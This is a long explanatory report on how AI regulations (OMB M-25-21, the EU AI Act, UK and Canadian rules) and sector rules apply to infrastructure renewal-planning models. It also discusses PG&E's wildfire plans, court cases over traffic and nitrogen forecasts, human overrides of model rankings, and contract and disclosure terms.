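San Diego Gas & Electric commissioned PA Consulting's review partly to meet California's filing requirements. Most owners of pipes, roads and bridges face no such requirements, although several governments have adopted AI rules that at first seem to cover planning models.

These rules differ in force. A statute or regulation binds everyone it covers, and a court or regulator can act on a breach. A government policy binds only the government's own departments. Guidance is not binding, but a regulator may ask a company why it ignored the advice.

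### The US memorandum on high-impact AI

The main US policy on government AI is the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). It binds federal agencies, including the Army Corps of Engineers, which maintains locks and dams, and it applies even when a contractor runs an agency's AI. It does not cover states, cities or private utilities, so most American pipes, roads and power lines fall outside it.

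The strict rules apply only to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests, including safety and critical infrastructure. The memorandum also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact. Two are close to renewal planning: safety-critical functions of critical infrastructure, and the design, construction or testing of public infrastructure that would be dangerous if it failed.

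Suppose the Corps has 500 lock gates and enough money to replace 20. If managers approve a model's top 20 with few changes, the model is clearly a principal basis for the decision. If engineers inspect 100 gates and treat the score as one factor among several, the agency can argue that the strict rules do not apply. Having a person approve the list does not by itself exempt the model from those rules, because AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight.

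Each agency makes this judgement itself. An official who thinks a listed use is not high-impact must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, who can disagree. Some officials read the high-impact category narrowly. *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (Alder, 2026) reports that the government's personnel agency considers AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants unlikely to need the extra scrutiny, although hiring is on the list. The same reasoning could exempt a program that ranks lock gates for an engineer.

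Before using a high-impact model, an agency must test it in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes. If the vendor withholds its code and data, the agency can send the vendor test records and examine the results. The agency also writes an impact assessment, which compares the model's expected benefit with that of the existing process and covers data quality, costs and dates for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the model reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. The agency must then watch for changes in the model, its data and its conditions of use.

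The invented utility did most of this voluntarily. The memorandum sets no minimum accuracy and does not require a test on later years, so an agency could comply by testing on a random split of its data, even if that makes the model look better than it is. The reviewer may also work for the person who wants the model approved.

An agency that cannot meet the requirements must stop using the model, but it faces no fine. The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a resident harmed by flooding has no claim against the agency under it.

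### Waivers and missed deadlines

A chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system after finding in writing that meeting the requirement would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical operations. The officer must renew the waiver every year, report it to the Office of Management and Budget within 30 days and publish a summary. Small, short pilots are exempt if the officer certifies them.

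Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply. FedScoop asked 28 of them about their progress for its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The EPA had reclassified an AI records system as not high-impact, and its one remaining high-impact system in use did not yet meet every requirement. NASA said that its only high-impact system had proper safeguards, but its own inventory showed that the independent review was not complete. The Department of Transportation, whose work is closest to infrastructure planning, did not reply and had not updated its inventory.

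The Department of Energy reclassified two office-assistant programs. This may well have been right, since such programs are rarely the main basis for a safety decision, but it shows how much depends on the label an agency chooses. The department also had one of the few waivers FedScoop found, which waived the requirement for independent review.

Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, reports that the Department of Homeland Security's revised directive lets the chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on certain uses. Critics object that these waivers need no independent review and never expire. But the waivers must be consistent with government-wide policy, so M-25-21's yearly renewal should still apply to waivers for high-impact systems.

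### Europe's "safety component"

The European Union's AI Act binds companies as well as public bodies. One of its high-risk categories covers AI intended as a safety component in managing and operating road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

None of the duties for this category applies yet. According to the law firm Cooley, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, mainly because the technical standards were not ready. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. However, public authorities must make their existing systems comply by 2 August 2030.

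Once the duties apply, the supplier of a high-risk system will have to manage its risks, check the quality of its data, document it, make it suitably accurate and monitor it after sale. Organisations that use the system will have to assign trained people to oversee it. Suppliers of infrastructure systems assess their own compliance, but national authorities can investigate a company and fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each country decides whether its own public bodies can be fined, and by how much.

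A planning model is probably not high-risk. McCann FitzGerald lists three conditions that must all be met. The AI must be a safety component, its use must concern one of the listed kinds of infrastructure, and the government must have designated the organisation using it as a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. The same model could therefore be high-risk at a big city's water company but not at a small neighbouring one that hasn't been designated.

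The first condition is the hardest for a planning model to meet, because a safety component has to protect the infrastructure directly. The AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure*, a European Commission page, gives draft examples:

| Safety component | Not a safety component |
|---|---|
| AI used as a water-pressure sensor | A tool that predicts when gas pipelines need maintenance |
| A program that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water | A tool that predicts when roads need maintenance |
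| A program that recognises heavy objects on weak bridges | A forecast of electricity demand |

The Commission leaves out the road-maintenance tool because the tool is one precaution among several and the road can operate safely without it. It leaves out the pipeline tool because separate safety systems keep working if the tool fails.

In McCann FitzGerald's summary, the six functions that make AI a safety component include detecting maintenance needs that could directly compromise the infrastructure if ignored. That wording alone could cover a model that finds failing gas mains, though the examples suggest that the answer depends on what else protects the public. Suppose a gas company surveys every main for leaks each year and uses a model to schedule replacements. If the model misses a bad main, the survey may still find the leak. If the company later stops surveying the mains that the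 model rates as safe, the public's protection depends partly on the model, and the case for calling it a safety component is much stronger. A company should therefore reconsider the classification whenever it changes how it uses a model, even if the code stays the same.

The July amendment partly supports the narrow reading. Cooley explains that AI that only assists users or improves performance is not automatically high-risk if its failure would not endanger health or safety. But a bad ranking of gas mains could endanger people, so a planning model's exclusion depends mostly on the word "directly".

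The examples also come from the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), published in May and not binding even when final. Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software, reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. The draft explains that authorities can re-examine a supplier's claim that a system in a listed category poses too little risk to count as high-risk, and can penalise a supplier that misclassified it to avoid the rules. Suppliers that make this claim still have to register the system. A planning model that is not a safety component needs no such exemption, so it would not appear in the register.

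### Britain and Canada

The UK has no general AI statute. Its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is government policy and is mandatory for central departments and some of the public bodies they sponsor. It covers tools that interact directly with the public or significantly influence decisions with a public effect. A model used to choose which motorways to resurface could well qualify. Local councils, which own most roads, can follow the standard voluntarily. It does not cover England's private water companies.

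A department complies by publishing a record explaining what the tool does, who is responsible for it, what data it uses, how staff use its output and what risks they have found. The department does not have to show that the tool outperforms a simpler rule, and it faces no fine for failing to publish. Compliance was slow at first, and a parliamentary committee reported in 2025 that departments had published only 33 records by that January. Even so, a published record would tell residents about a model they might not otherwise know exists.

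The Treasury's Green Book, the government's guide to appraising public spending, has more influence on funding. A business case has to compare several options with carrying on as usual, estimate their costs and benefits, allow for optimism in those estimates, and show how the conclusion would change if key assumptions were wrong. The Aqua Book covers the quality of the underlying analysis. Both are guidance, but departments need Treasury approval for large projects and can lose funding if their case is weak.

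These rules apply to a planning model through the spending it supports. If a department requests £500 million because a model forecasts many bridge failures, the Treasury can ask how much of the case would still hold if the forecast were 30% too high. It is much less likely to examine why the model ranks one bridge above another.

Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in force since 2019, is stricter but covers different decisions. It binds federal departments that use a system to make an administrative decision, or a related assessment, about a client. Before using the system, a department must score its likely impact on a four-level scale, publish the result and test the data for bias. It must then monitor outcomes, and systems above the lowest level need peer review. The government handles breaches under its internal compliance rules.

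The directive does not apply to a model that ranks federal bridges, because such a model does not assess a client. It would apply if a department used a model to decide which homeowners received a grant to replace their lead pipes, because that decision is about particular people.

### California's wildfire plans

Some sector rules apply to planning models whether or not anyone calls them AI. California law requires electricity companies to file wildfire prevention plans, which the Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety reviews. The office's February 2025 guidelines, which cover plans for 2026 to 2028, require companies to describe each risk model's purpose, inputs, assumptions and limits, and to explain how they checked its calculations and compared its results with evidence. Companies must also report how they control new versions and arrange independent review.

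The office can require a company to revise its plan or can refuse to approve it. The state's utilities commission can penalise a company that does not substantially comply with an approved plan. These powers give companies some reason to follow the documentation rules, but the rules set no minimum accuracy.

PG&E's latest plan shows what the office can achieve. Reviewers raised 12 critical issues, one of which was that the company had misrepresented how it chose its projects. PG&E had ranked circuit segments by total risk, although it mostly uses risk per mile when deciding which lines to strengthen. The office ordered it to redo two tables. In its response, PG&E (2025) ranked 11,800 segments by risk per mile. Three of the top five were:

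| Rank | Segment | Length in miles | Risk per mile | Main source of risk | Risk per mile planned for 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dunbar | 0.00 | 176 | Safety power shutoffs | 176 |
| 2 | Pueblo | 0.01 | 126 | Safety power shutoffs | 122 |
| 5 | Balch | 0.12 | 73 | Wildfire | 25 |

Dunbar's length rounds to 0.00 miles, so it is under about 26 feet (0.005 miles). At 176 points per mile, its total risk is less than one point. Balch ranks lower, at 73 points per mile, but it is 0.12 miles long, so its total risk is about nine points. PG&E wrote that very short segments artificially inflate risk per mile, and that it does not use this table to set priorities. Each of its programmes has its own list. The plan shows no reduction in Dunbar's risk by 2028.

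The regulator made PG&E correct its description of its priorities but did not make it change them. The new table is closer to the company's method in one respect, but it now includes the tiny segments that PG&E leaves out when it chooses lines to strengthen. A regulator that wants to know how a model affects spending should ask for the list that staff actually use.

### Half the value for money

The office also found that PG&E had not justified its choice between burying lines and covering the wires with insulation. PG&E compares the options in two ways:

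cost-benefit ratio = benefits ÷ costs

net benefit = benefits − costs

It considers burying a line with a lower ratio than covered wires if burial has the higher net benefit and at least half the ratio. Both ratios must exceed 1. The covered wires would also have sensitive settings that cut the power quickly after a fault. Here is an invented example:

| | Covered wires | Buried line |
|---|---|---|
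| Cost | $1 million | $3 million |
| Benefits | $6 million | $10 million |
| Cost-benefit ratio | 6 | 3.3 |
| Net benefit | $5 million | $7 million |

The buried line's ratio is 56% of the other option's and its net benefit is higher, so it qualifies. The office asked why the threshold was 50%.

PG&E called the threshold discretionary but not arbitrary, and gave two main reasons. The first is that its model leaves out important local risks. The model's data on escape routes are often available only by city or county, while engineers can check whether a particular road is narrow enough for a fallen pole to block it. Its data on trees date from when PG&E built the model, and a tree that was healthy then may have died since. These are good reasons to have engineers review the model's results, but they do not show why the threshold should be half rather than, say, 80%.

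The other reason is that early cost estimates are rough, and the final cost can be half or double the estimate. But this uncertainty also counts against burial, because if the buried line in the example cost $6 million, its net benefit would fall to $4 million, less than that of covered wires. Net benefit per line can also mislead when money is limited. The $3 million for one buried line would pay for covered wires on three similar lines, for a total net benefit of $15 million instead of $7 million.

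The office's question did not settle which option is better, but it put PG&E's reasoning on the public record, where others can dispute it.

### Highway plans and energy guidance

US highway law ties federal money to planning. A regulation, 23 CFR Part 515, requires each state to have a risk-based asset management plan for the pavements and bridges on the National Highway System, the country's main roads. The plan must cover at least ten years and include the condition of the assets, the cost of managing them over their whole lives, the main risks, and a spending strategy.

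States must use management systems that can forecast deterioration, compare the costs and benefits of different treatments, and recommend programmes of work within a budget. The regulation therefore applies directly to planning models, whether they use regression formulas or machine learning. A related regulation requires a data quality programme for pavement measurements, with checks on the equipment and on samples of the data.

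The Federal Highway Administration certifies each state's planning process and checks every year whether the state is carrying out its plan. If a state does not develop and implement a compliant plan, the federal government pays at most 65% of the cost of projects in the main highway programme, instead of the usual 80%. On $100 million of work, the state would pay at least $15 million more.

The regulation gives states a strong incentive to have a plan, but a weak one to test a model. The yearly check compares planned and actual spending on broad types of work, such as preservation and reconstruction. If a state plans to spend $200 million on preserving bridges and does so, it could pass even if a faulty model sends half the money to bridges that did not need it. The regulation does not require the state to compare old forecasts with how the bridges actually aged.

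Energy regulation in Great Britain has firmer rules on assets than on AI. In 2025, the energy regulator, Ofgem, published guidance on the ethical use of AI, including in planning models. It recommends clear responsibility, risk assessment, skilled staff and controls in proportion to the risk. The guidance adds no new legal duties, but companies must still meet their licence conditions when they use AI.

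Ofgem's price controls, which limit what network companies can charge, have more effect. The companies use agreed methods to put a monetary value on the risk from ageing equipment, and they commit to reducing that risk by a set amount. A company that falls short without a good reason can lose funding. The regulator can therefore check the result, but that result is a modelled risk and could be wrong if the agreed method is wrong.

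### How much general AI law leaves out

General AI law mostly does not cover the planning models that cities and utilities use. The Canadian directive excludes models that assess only assets, the EU's draft examples exclude most predictive maintenance, and the US memorandum applies only to the federal government. These rules are more likely to apply to a US federal agency that follows a model's list closely, or to a European company that lets a model replace its inspections.

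M-25-21's definition of AI leaves another gap. It covers even the simplest statistical model that learns from data, but not a system that only follows rules written by people. San Diego Gas & Electric's fixed-formula planning model would not count as AI, although a mistake in a formula can lead a utility to bury the wrong power line just as easily as a mistake in a decision tree. California's rules cover both kinds of model, which makes more sense when the danger comes from the spending decision.

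Sector rules have stronger penalties, but they mostly require checks of documents, processes and totals. The EPA's lead-pipe rule is unusual in requiring crews to look at randomly chosen pipes. US federal law requires water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess the resilience of their pipes and other assets every five years, but it doesn't require them to test the model that ranks water mains for renewal. If the invented utility were a US city's water department, none of the rules in the table would require it to run its sealed test.

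| Rule | Whom it binds | Does it reach a model that only ranks spending? | Testing and monitoring | Who checks | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 | US federal agencies | Yes, if the ranking is a principal basis for the decision | Tests before use, then monitoring | A reviewer inside the agency | The agency must stop using the model |
| EU AI Act | Suppliers and users of AI | Probably not | Extensive for safety components, from December 2027 | The supplier, then national authorities | Orders and fines |
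| UK transparency standard | Central departments and some public bodies | Possibly | None; a public record | The department and its readers | No fine |
| UK Green Book | Central government, through spending approval | Indirectly | Tests of assumptions; later evaluation | The Treasury | Possible loss of funding |
| Canada's directive | Federal departments | No | Bias tests, peer review and monitoring for decisions about clients | The department and peer reviewers | Internal measures |
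| California's wildfire rules | Electricity companies | Yes | Documented validation and independent review | The state safety office | Revision or rejection of the plan |
| US highway rules | State transport departments | Yes | Data checks, but no test of forecasts | The Federal Highway Administration | A smaller federal share |
| Ofgem's AI guidance | Nobody | Yes, as advice | In proportion to risk | The company | None, unless it also breaches its licence |

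## Who answers for a decision a model shaped

Even where no AI rule covers a planning model, someone has to be able to explain why a utility dug up one street and left another alone. If nobody settles in advance who that is, the supplier can blame the utility's records, and the official who approved the list can blame the supplier. The invented utility could divide the responsibility like this:

| Who | What they answer for | What they need in the decision record |
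|---|---|---|
| Modeller | The choice of inputs, the tests and the stated uncertainty | Model version, inputs, score and later outcome |
| Supplier | Delivering the version that the utility tested, and reporting known faults | Model version and any errors that staff found |
| Asset engineer | Each change to the list | Score, uncertainty and alternatives |
| Approving official | The decision to spend the money | All of these, with the number of overrides and the reasons for them |
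| Regulator | Checking that the utility followed its own method | The complete record, including outcomes |

The National Academies' guide for state transport departments says an agency can write a model's code, adapt open-source code or buy a product. An agency that adapts open-source code has no supplier, so its own staff do the work a supplier would otherwise do. The guide also suggests making at least one person responsible for watching the model's data and performance for drift.

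The approving official answers to the public for the whole decision, including faults in a model the utility bought. She can't check the code herself, but she can ask whether an independent reviewer has, and she can read the reasons for the overrides before she signs.

### A decision record for one main

In December 2025, the utility's 1958 cast-iron main ranked just below the cutoff for renewal. An engineer added it to the list:

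| Entry | The 1958 main |
|---|---|
| Model version | 3.1, using breaks logged by 1 December 2025 |
| Inputs | Cast iron, clay soil, no logged break since 2005 |
| Score | 5% chance of a break in 2026 |
| Rank | 520th by the model, 4,900th by age, 6,100th by past breaks |
| Uncertainty | About 5% of test segments with similar scores broke. In 100 retrained versions of the model, the main usually ranked between 300th and 900th. |
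| Alternatives | Wait a year; reline for $50,000; replace for $90,000, or for about $60,000 if a gas company shares the digging |
| Override | Replace this main instead of the segment ranked 400th |
| Reason | The gas company will open the street in April 2026. |
| Who decided | An engineer proposed the swap on 8 December. The head of asset planning approved it on 15 December. |
| Outcome by December 2026 | Crews replaced the main in May for $63,000 and found that its wall had lost a third of its thickness. The segment left out did not break. |

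Suppose the segment ranked 400th had a 5.5% chance of breaking each year and would also have cost $90,000 to replace. If a break does $20,000 of harm and a new pipe has a 0.5% chance of breaking each year, replacing that segment would have avoided $1,000 of harm a year, compared with $900 for the 1958 main. The engineer gave up $100 a year in avoided harm to save $27,000, which was a good trade.

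The outcome is weak evidence of whether the engineer was right, because the segment left out had a 94.5% chance of surviving the year anyway. A single decision is better judged by what people knew when they made it. Outcomes become informative when the utility can combine hundreds of them.

Staff should write down their reason for each override in December, because a reason given only after a pipe bursts may be an excuse. This need not take long, because the utility already saves the model's entries each December and staff would add reasons only for the overrides. PG&E kept no such record for its 2021 wildfire model, so reviewers could not tell how the model had changed the company's choice of work.

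### When engineers overrule the ranking

An override is most likely to help when the engineer has information that the model's data lacks, such as the gas company's plans, and is more likely to do harm when the data already includes that information. For example, an engineer who moves a main up the list because it is old counts its age twice if age is one of the model's inputs.

Some of the best evidence on overriding a model comes from business. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments*, studied more than 60,000 sales forecasts at four companies where staff could adjust a computer's figures. The adjustments improved accuracy on average at three of the companies. Large adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often made the forecasts worse. Raising a forecast was much less likely to help than lowering it.

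One plausible explanation is that staff made large changes when they had specific news and small ones out of habit, and that many of the increases came from optimism. Pipe engineers may have less chance than sales forecasters to improve with practice, because they may wait years to learn the result, while forecasters learn it within weeks or months.

Overrides can easily shrink a model's advantage. If the utility's engineers removed 60 segments with an average 7.5% chance of breaking from the list and added 60 with a 1% chance, the list would include about four fewer segments that break. That is a third of the model's lead of 12 over the past-breaks rule.

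The utility cannot easily tell which kind of override its engineers are making. It can count later breaks in the segments they remove from the replacement list, because those pipes stay in the ground. But the segments they add get new pipe, so the utility never learns whether the old pipe would have broken.

A coin toss solves this problem. For each proposed swap, the engineer names one segment to remove from the list and one to add, and the coin toss decides whether the utility makes the swap. Either way, the utility renews one of the pair and leaves the other in the ground for a year. Suppose engineers propose 40 swaps a year because they disagree with the model about risk. After five years, the utility will have left in the ground about 100 segments they wanted to remove and 100 they wanted to add, each for a year. If 4 of the first group and 11 of the second broke, the engineers probably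 improved the list, although chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about one time in eight.

The utility should exempt urgent safety work and swaps made to save money, like the one for the 1958 main. It should judge those swaps by their cost. If it is unwilling to toss coins, it can still compare the breaks on removed segments with the number the model predicted, which tests half of each swap.

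An agency can also overrule a model completely, as Flint's contractor did in 2018, and it should record the reason for that too.

### A toll road in its own baseline

Three court cases show what judges look for when they examine the models behind public works. The models were all conventional. The two American cases involved land-use and traffic forecasts, and the Dutch case involved a pollution calculator.

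The American cases were decided under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study the effects of major projects and compare the projects with alternatives, including doing nothing. An agency that has done this properly may still choose a harmful project.

*North Carolina Wildlife Federation v. North Carolina Department of Transportation* (Motz, 2012) is a federal appeals court ruling on a 20-mile toll road near Charlotte that would cost about $800 million. State and federal highway agencies had compared the region's future with and without the road. For the "no build" forecast, they used figures from a local planning body, whose model divided the area into 571 zones and predicted growth in each. One factor in the model was travel time to jobs, which the planning body had calculated using a future road network that included the toll road.

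The "no build" forecast therefore assumed, in part, that the road existed. Shorter journeys to work encourage house building, so the comparison could hide development that the road would cause. The agencies' first figures showed more traffic in 2035 without the road than with it, which was an early warning sign. When environmental groups questioned this result, the agencies lowered the "no build" figure without explaining the error.

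The groups and the US Fish and Wildlife Service asked repeatedly whether the baseline included the road. The agencies' consultant said it did not, and the agencies said the same in their final decision. The agencies did not admit that the baseline included the road until the groups sued.

The court ruled that the agencies had broken the law by failing to disclose the assumption and by giving the public false answers. It did not decide whether they could use the data. The planning body had built the model and the consultant had vouched for it, but the agencies had to answer for the work of both. Motz called the consultant's checks patently inadequate.

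The agencies restudied the road and approved it again. The Fourth Circuit rejected the groups' next appeal in *Clean Air Carolina v. North Carolina Department of Transportation* (2016), and the road opened in 2018.

### An unexplained override in Wisconsin

Wisconsin's transport department wanted to widen 19 miles of Highway 23 from two lanes to four. It had two forecasting tools, one that projected past traffic counts forward and a travel model that used population, jobs and road networks. If the travel model's forecast was more than 10% higher, the department's policy was to choose a compromise. For example, forecasts of 7,800 and 9,500 vehicles a day would lead to a compromise of 8,580.

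Opponents thought the forecasts were too high because traffic had been falling since about 2005. In *1000 Friends of Wisconsin Inc v. United States Department of Transportation* (2015), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin accepted the choice of tools, because an agency may use its own method unless the method is irrational. But the department had published only the final figures, so nobody could see how it had produced them. New state projections also showed the local population growing only about a third as fast as before, and the department had not explained how this affected its forecasts. The court cancelled the federal approval and ordered the agencies to publish each tool's result and explain any adjustment or compromise.

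The new document showed that the department had broken its own rule. Adelman (2016), in *1000 Friends of Wisconsin Inc v. United States Department of Transportation*, found that the department had used the travel model's forecast throughout, even on four of seven road segments where it was 12% to 18% above the other forecast. The department replied that both forecasts were within 10% of their average. The published method did not mention this reason, so Adelman rejected it as one that seemed to have been invented afterwards and refused to restore the approval.

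The appeals court dismissed the case in 2017 because the state lacked standing, according to AASHTO's case summary, *1000 Friends of Wisconsin v. USDOT*. It did not rule on the forecasts, although the decision is sometimes cited as if it had. The lower court's order bound the US Department of Transportation, which had not appealed, so a win for the state could not have restored the federal money. Justia's *1000 Friends of Wisconsin, Inc v. Wisconsin Department of Transportation* (2017) adds that Wisconsin could still widen the road at its own expense, because NEPA applies only to the federal government. For the same reason, NEPA would not cover a city that renews water mains with its own money.

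American agencies may now find such cases easier to win, because in 2025 the White House's Council on Environmental Quality withdrew the regulations these courts had applied and the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies in NEPA cases. Agencies would probably still find it hard to defend false answers to direct questions.

### The Dutch nitrogen calculator

In Raad van State (2017), the Dutch Council of State ruled on permits for livestock farms. The farms had to use AERIUS, a government program that calculates how much nitrogen a project will deposit on protected nature areas. Officials granted permits partly because they expected other measures to reduce nitrogen pollution.

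The Council warned that people could face a "black box" if they could not see the choices, data and assumptions behind a partly automated decision, which would put them at a disadvantage in court. It ruled that the responsible ministers had to publish this information in full, in good time and without waiting for a request, so that others could check and dispute it.

The ministers had not done enough. Officials forecast that three measures would cut ammonia emissions by 13.4 kilotons a year but counted on only 6.4, and argued that the margin of 7.0 would cover any shortfall. The Council found no evidence that this margin was large enough. It also found that the monitoring data, which could arrive 23 months late, showed total nitrogen but not each measure's contribution. Officials would not know which measure to fix if pollution fell too slowly.

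The ruling also affected public works, because road projects used the same programme. In Raad van State (2019), the Council annulled the plan to widen Utrecht's ring road, a case it had put on hold while the EU's Court of Justice considered the programme. It annulled the plan because the programme broke EU nature law, not because AERIUS was opaque. But the duty to publish has lasted, and Tilburg University's *Algorithmic government* reports that Dutch administrative courts have since applied the Council's test to other automated decisions.

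### Comparing forecasts with what happened

None of these courts checked whether a forecast came true. An agency can follow every disclosure rule and still forecast badly, so somebody has to compare predictions with results.

In the US, a local agency that receives a large federal "New Starts" grant for a rail or bus line must carry out a before-and-after study. It saves its forecasts at set stages of planning and compares them with results about two years after the line opens. The study covers what was built, the service provided, construction and operating costs, and ridership, and the agency must explain any differences between the forecasts and the results.

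Saving forecasts from several stages helps show where an error began. Suppose an agency forecast 20,000 riders a day in early planning and 30,000 when it applied for the grant, and the line now carries 19,000. The agency would then look for the error in what changed between the two forecasts. The study comes too late to alter the line, but it can improve the next forecast. Its main weakness is that the agency is examining its own work.

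*Traffic Forecasting Accuracy Assessment Research* (2020), a study for the National Academies, covered about 1,300 road projects that had opened. Traffic was on average about 6% below the forecast. The average error in either direction was 17%, and on 90% of projects traffic was between 38% below and 37% above the forecast. A planner with a forecast of 20,000 vehicles a day could therefore ask whether the road would still be worth building for 12,400 and whether it could carry 27,400.

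Such errors often make no difference to the design. For 95% of the roads, the forecast was accurate to within half a lane of traffic. Another 4% could have had fewer lanes, and 1% needed more.

The researchers also looked for the causes of error on particular projects, by correcting inputs such as population, jobs and fuel prices:

| Project | Traffic compared with forecast | Gap left after correcting inputs |
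|---|---|---|
| Eastown Road extension, Ohio | −43% | −28% |
| Indian Street Bridge, Florida | −60% | −56% |
| Central Artery Tunnel, Boston (new links) | −16% | −10% |
| Cynthiana bypass, Kentucky | −27% | −8% |
| US-41, Wisconsin | −5% | −6% |

They conclude that wrong inputs explained most of the error in four of the five projects. On these figures, that is true only of the Cynthiana bypass, where the main error was in the forecast of traffic from outside the area. A forecaster who blames the economy for an inaccurate forecast may be right, but should have to show the calculation.

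The average error was 17% for regional travel models and 22% for projections of past traffic counts. Wisconsin's department may therefore have had a good reason to prefer its travel model on Highway 23. If the department had written that reason down and changed its policy before using the figures, it would have had a much stronger case.

These averages may not hold for other roads, because the researchers used whatever forecasts agencies had kept. Few agencies archive their forecasts, which the researchers found was their biggest obstacle. The most accurate agencies had an average error of about 14% and the least accurate 32%, but some of that gap may be because some agencies had easier projects to forecast.

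### What to put in the contract

A utility that buys a model can keep these records only if the contract allows it. The main terms would be:

| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Data | The utility owns its records and every score. The supplier lists all other data it uses and asks permission before using the utility's records for other customers. |
| Test access | The utility and its reviewer can run the exact version in use, including on old data. The supplier gives notice of any change, and the utility can keep the old version until it has tested the new one. |
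| Outcomes | The supplier submits its list before it sees the year's breaks. The utility can end the contract if the model's lead over the better baseline rule falls below the agreed margin. |
| Explanation | The supplier discloses its assumptions and helps the utility to answer questions from residents, regulators and courts. |
| Exit | The utility receives all its scores, inputs and documents in a usable format, and can run the last version for a year while it finds a replacement. |

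The utility's right to end the contract matters more than its right to compensation. If the contract caps the supplier's liability at one year's fee, the utility could recover at most $100,000 of the $36 million it spent acting on a bad list.

The utility should not pay a bonus based on breaks prevented, because nobody can count them. It also should not base a bonus on the share of dug-up pipes in poor condition, because that would reward the supplier for choosing obviously corroded pipes, even where a break would do little harm.

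### What to tell residents

Some public bodies must by law publish details of their models. The invented utility could do so voluntarily, in a one-page annual report that names the official responsible and explains what the model predicts. The page would also give the number of breaks that the model and the past-breaks rule each caught in testing, the number of overrides, and the main reasons for them.

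A resident is more likely to ask why the crews skipped her street. A useful answer would tell her the pipe's age and material, its recorded breaks, roughly where it ranks, when the utility will look at it again, and how to report a break missing from the log. If her street has flooded twice and the log has no breaks there, her complaint could help the utility correct the model's data as well as its decision about her street.

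Utilities have two common objections to publishing such details. One is security, since a map of the weakest mains serving hospitals could help an attacker. That is a good reason to withhold exact locations, valve positions and the names of critical customers, but a weak one for withholding test results or a list of streets where crews will soon be digging in plain view. The utility can publish scores by neighbourhood, answer residents about their own streets, and show the full map to its regulator and reviewer.

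The other objection is that disclosure would give away a supplier's trade secrets. A confidential review avoids this, and a judge can often inspect the code privately. But the public then has to trust the reviewer, so the utility should also publish the model's assumptions and test results.

The American highway agencies could have published everything that the courts found missing without releasing a line of code.
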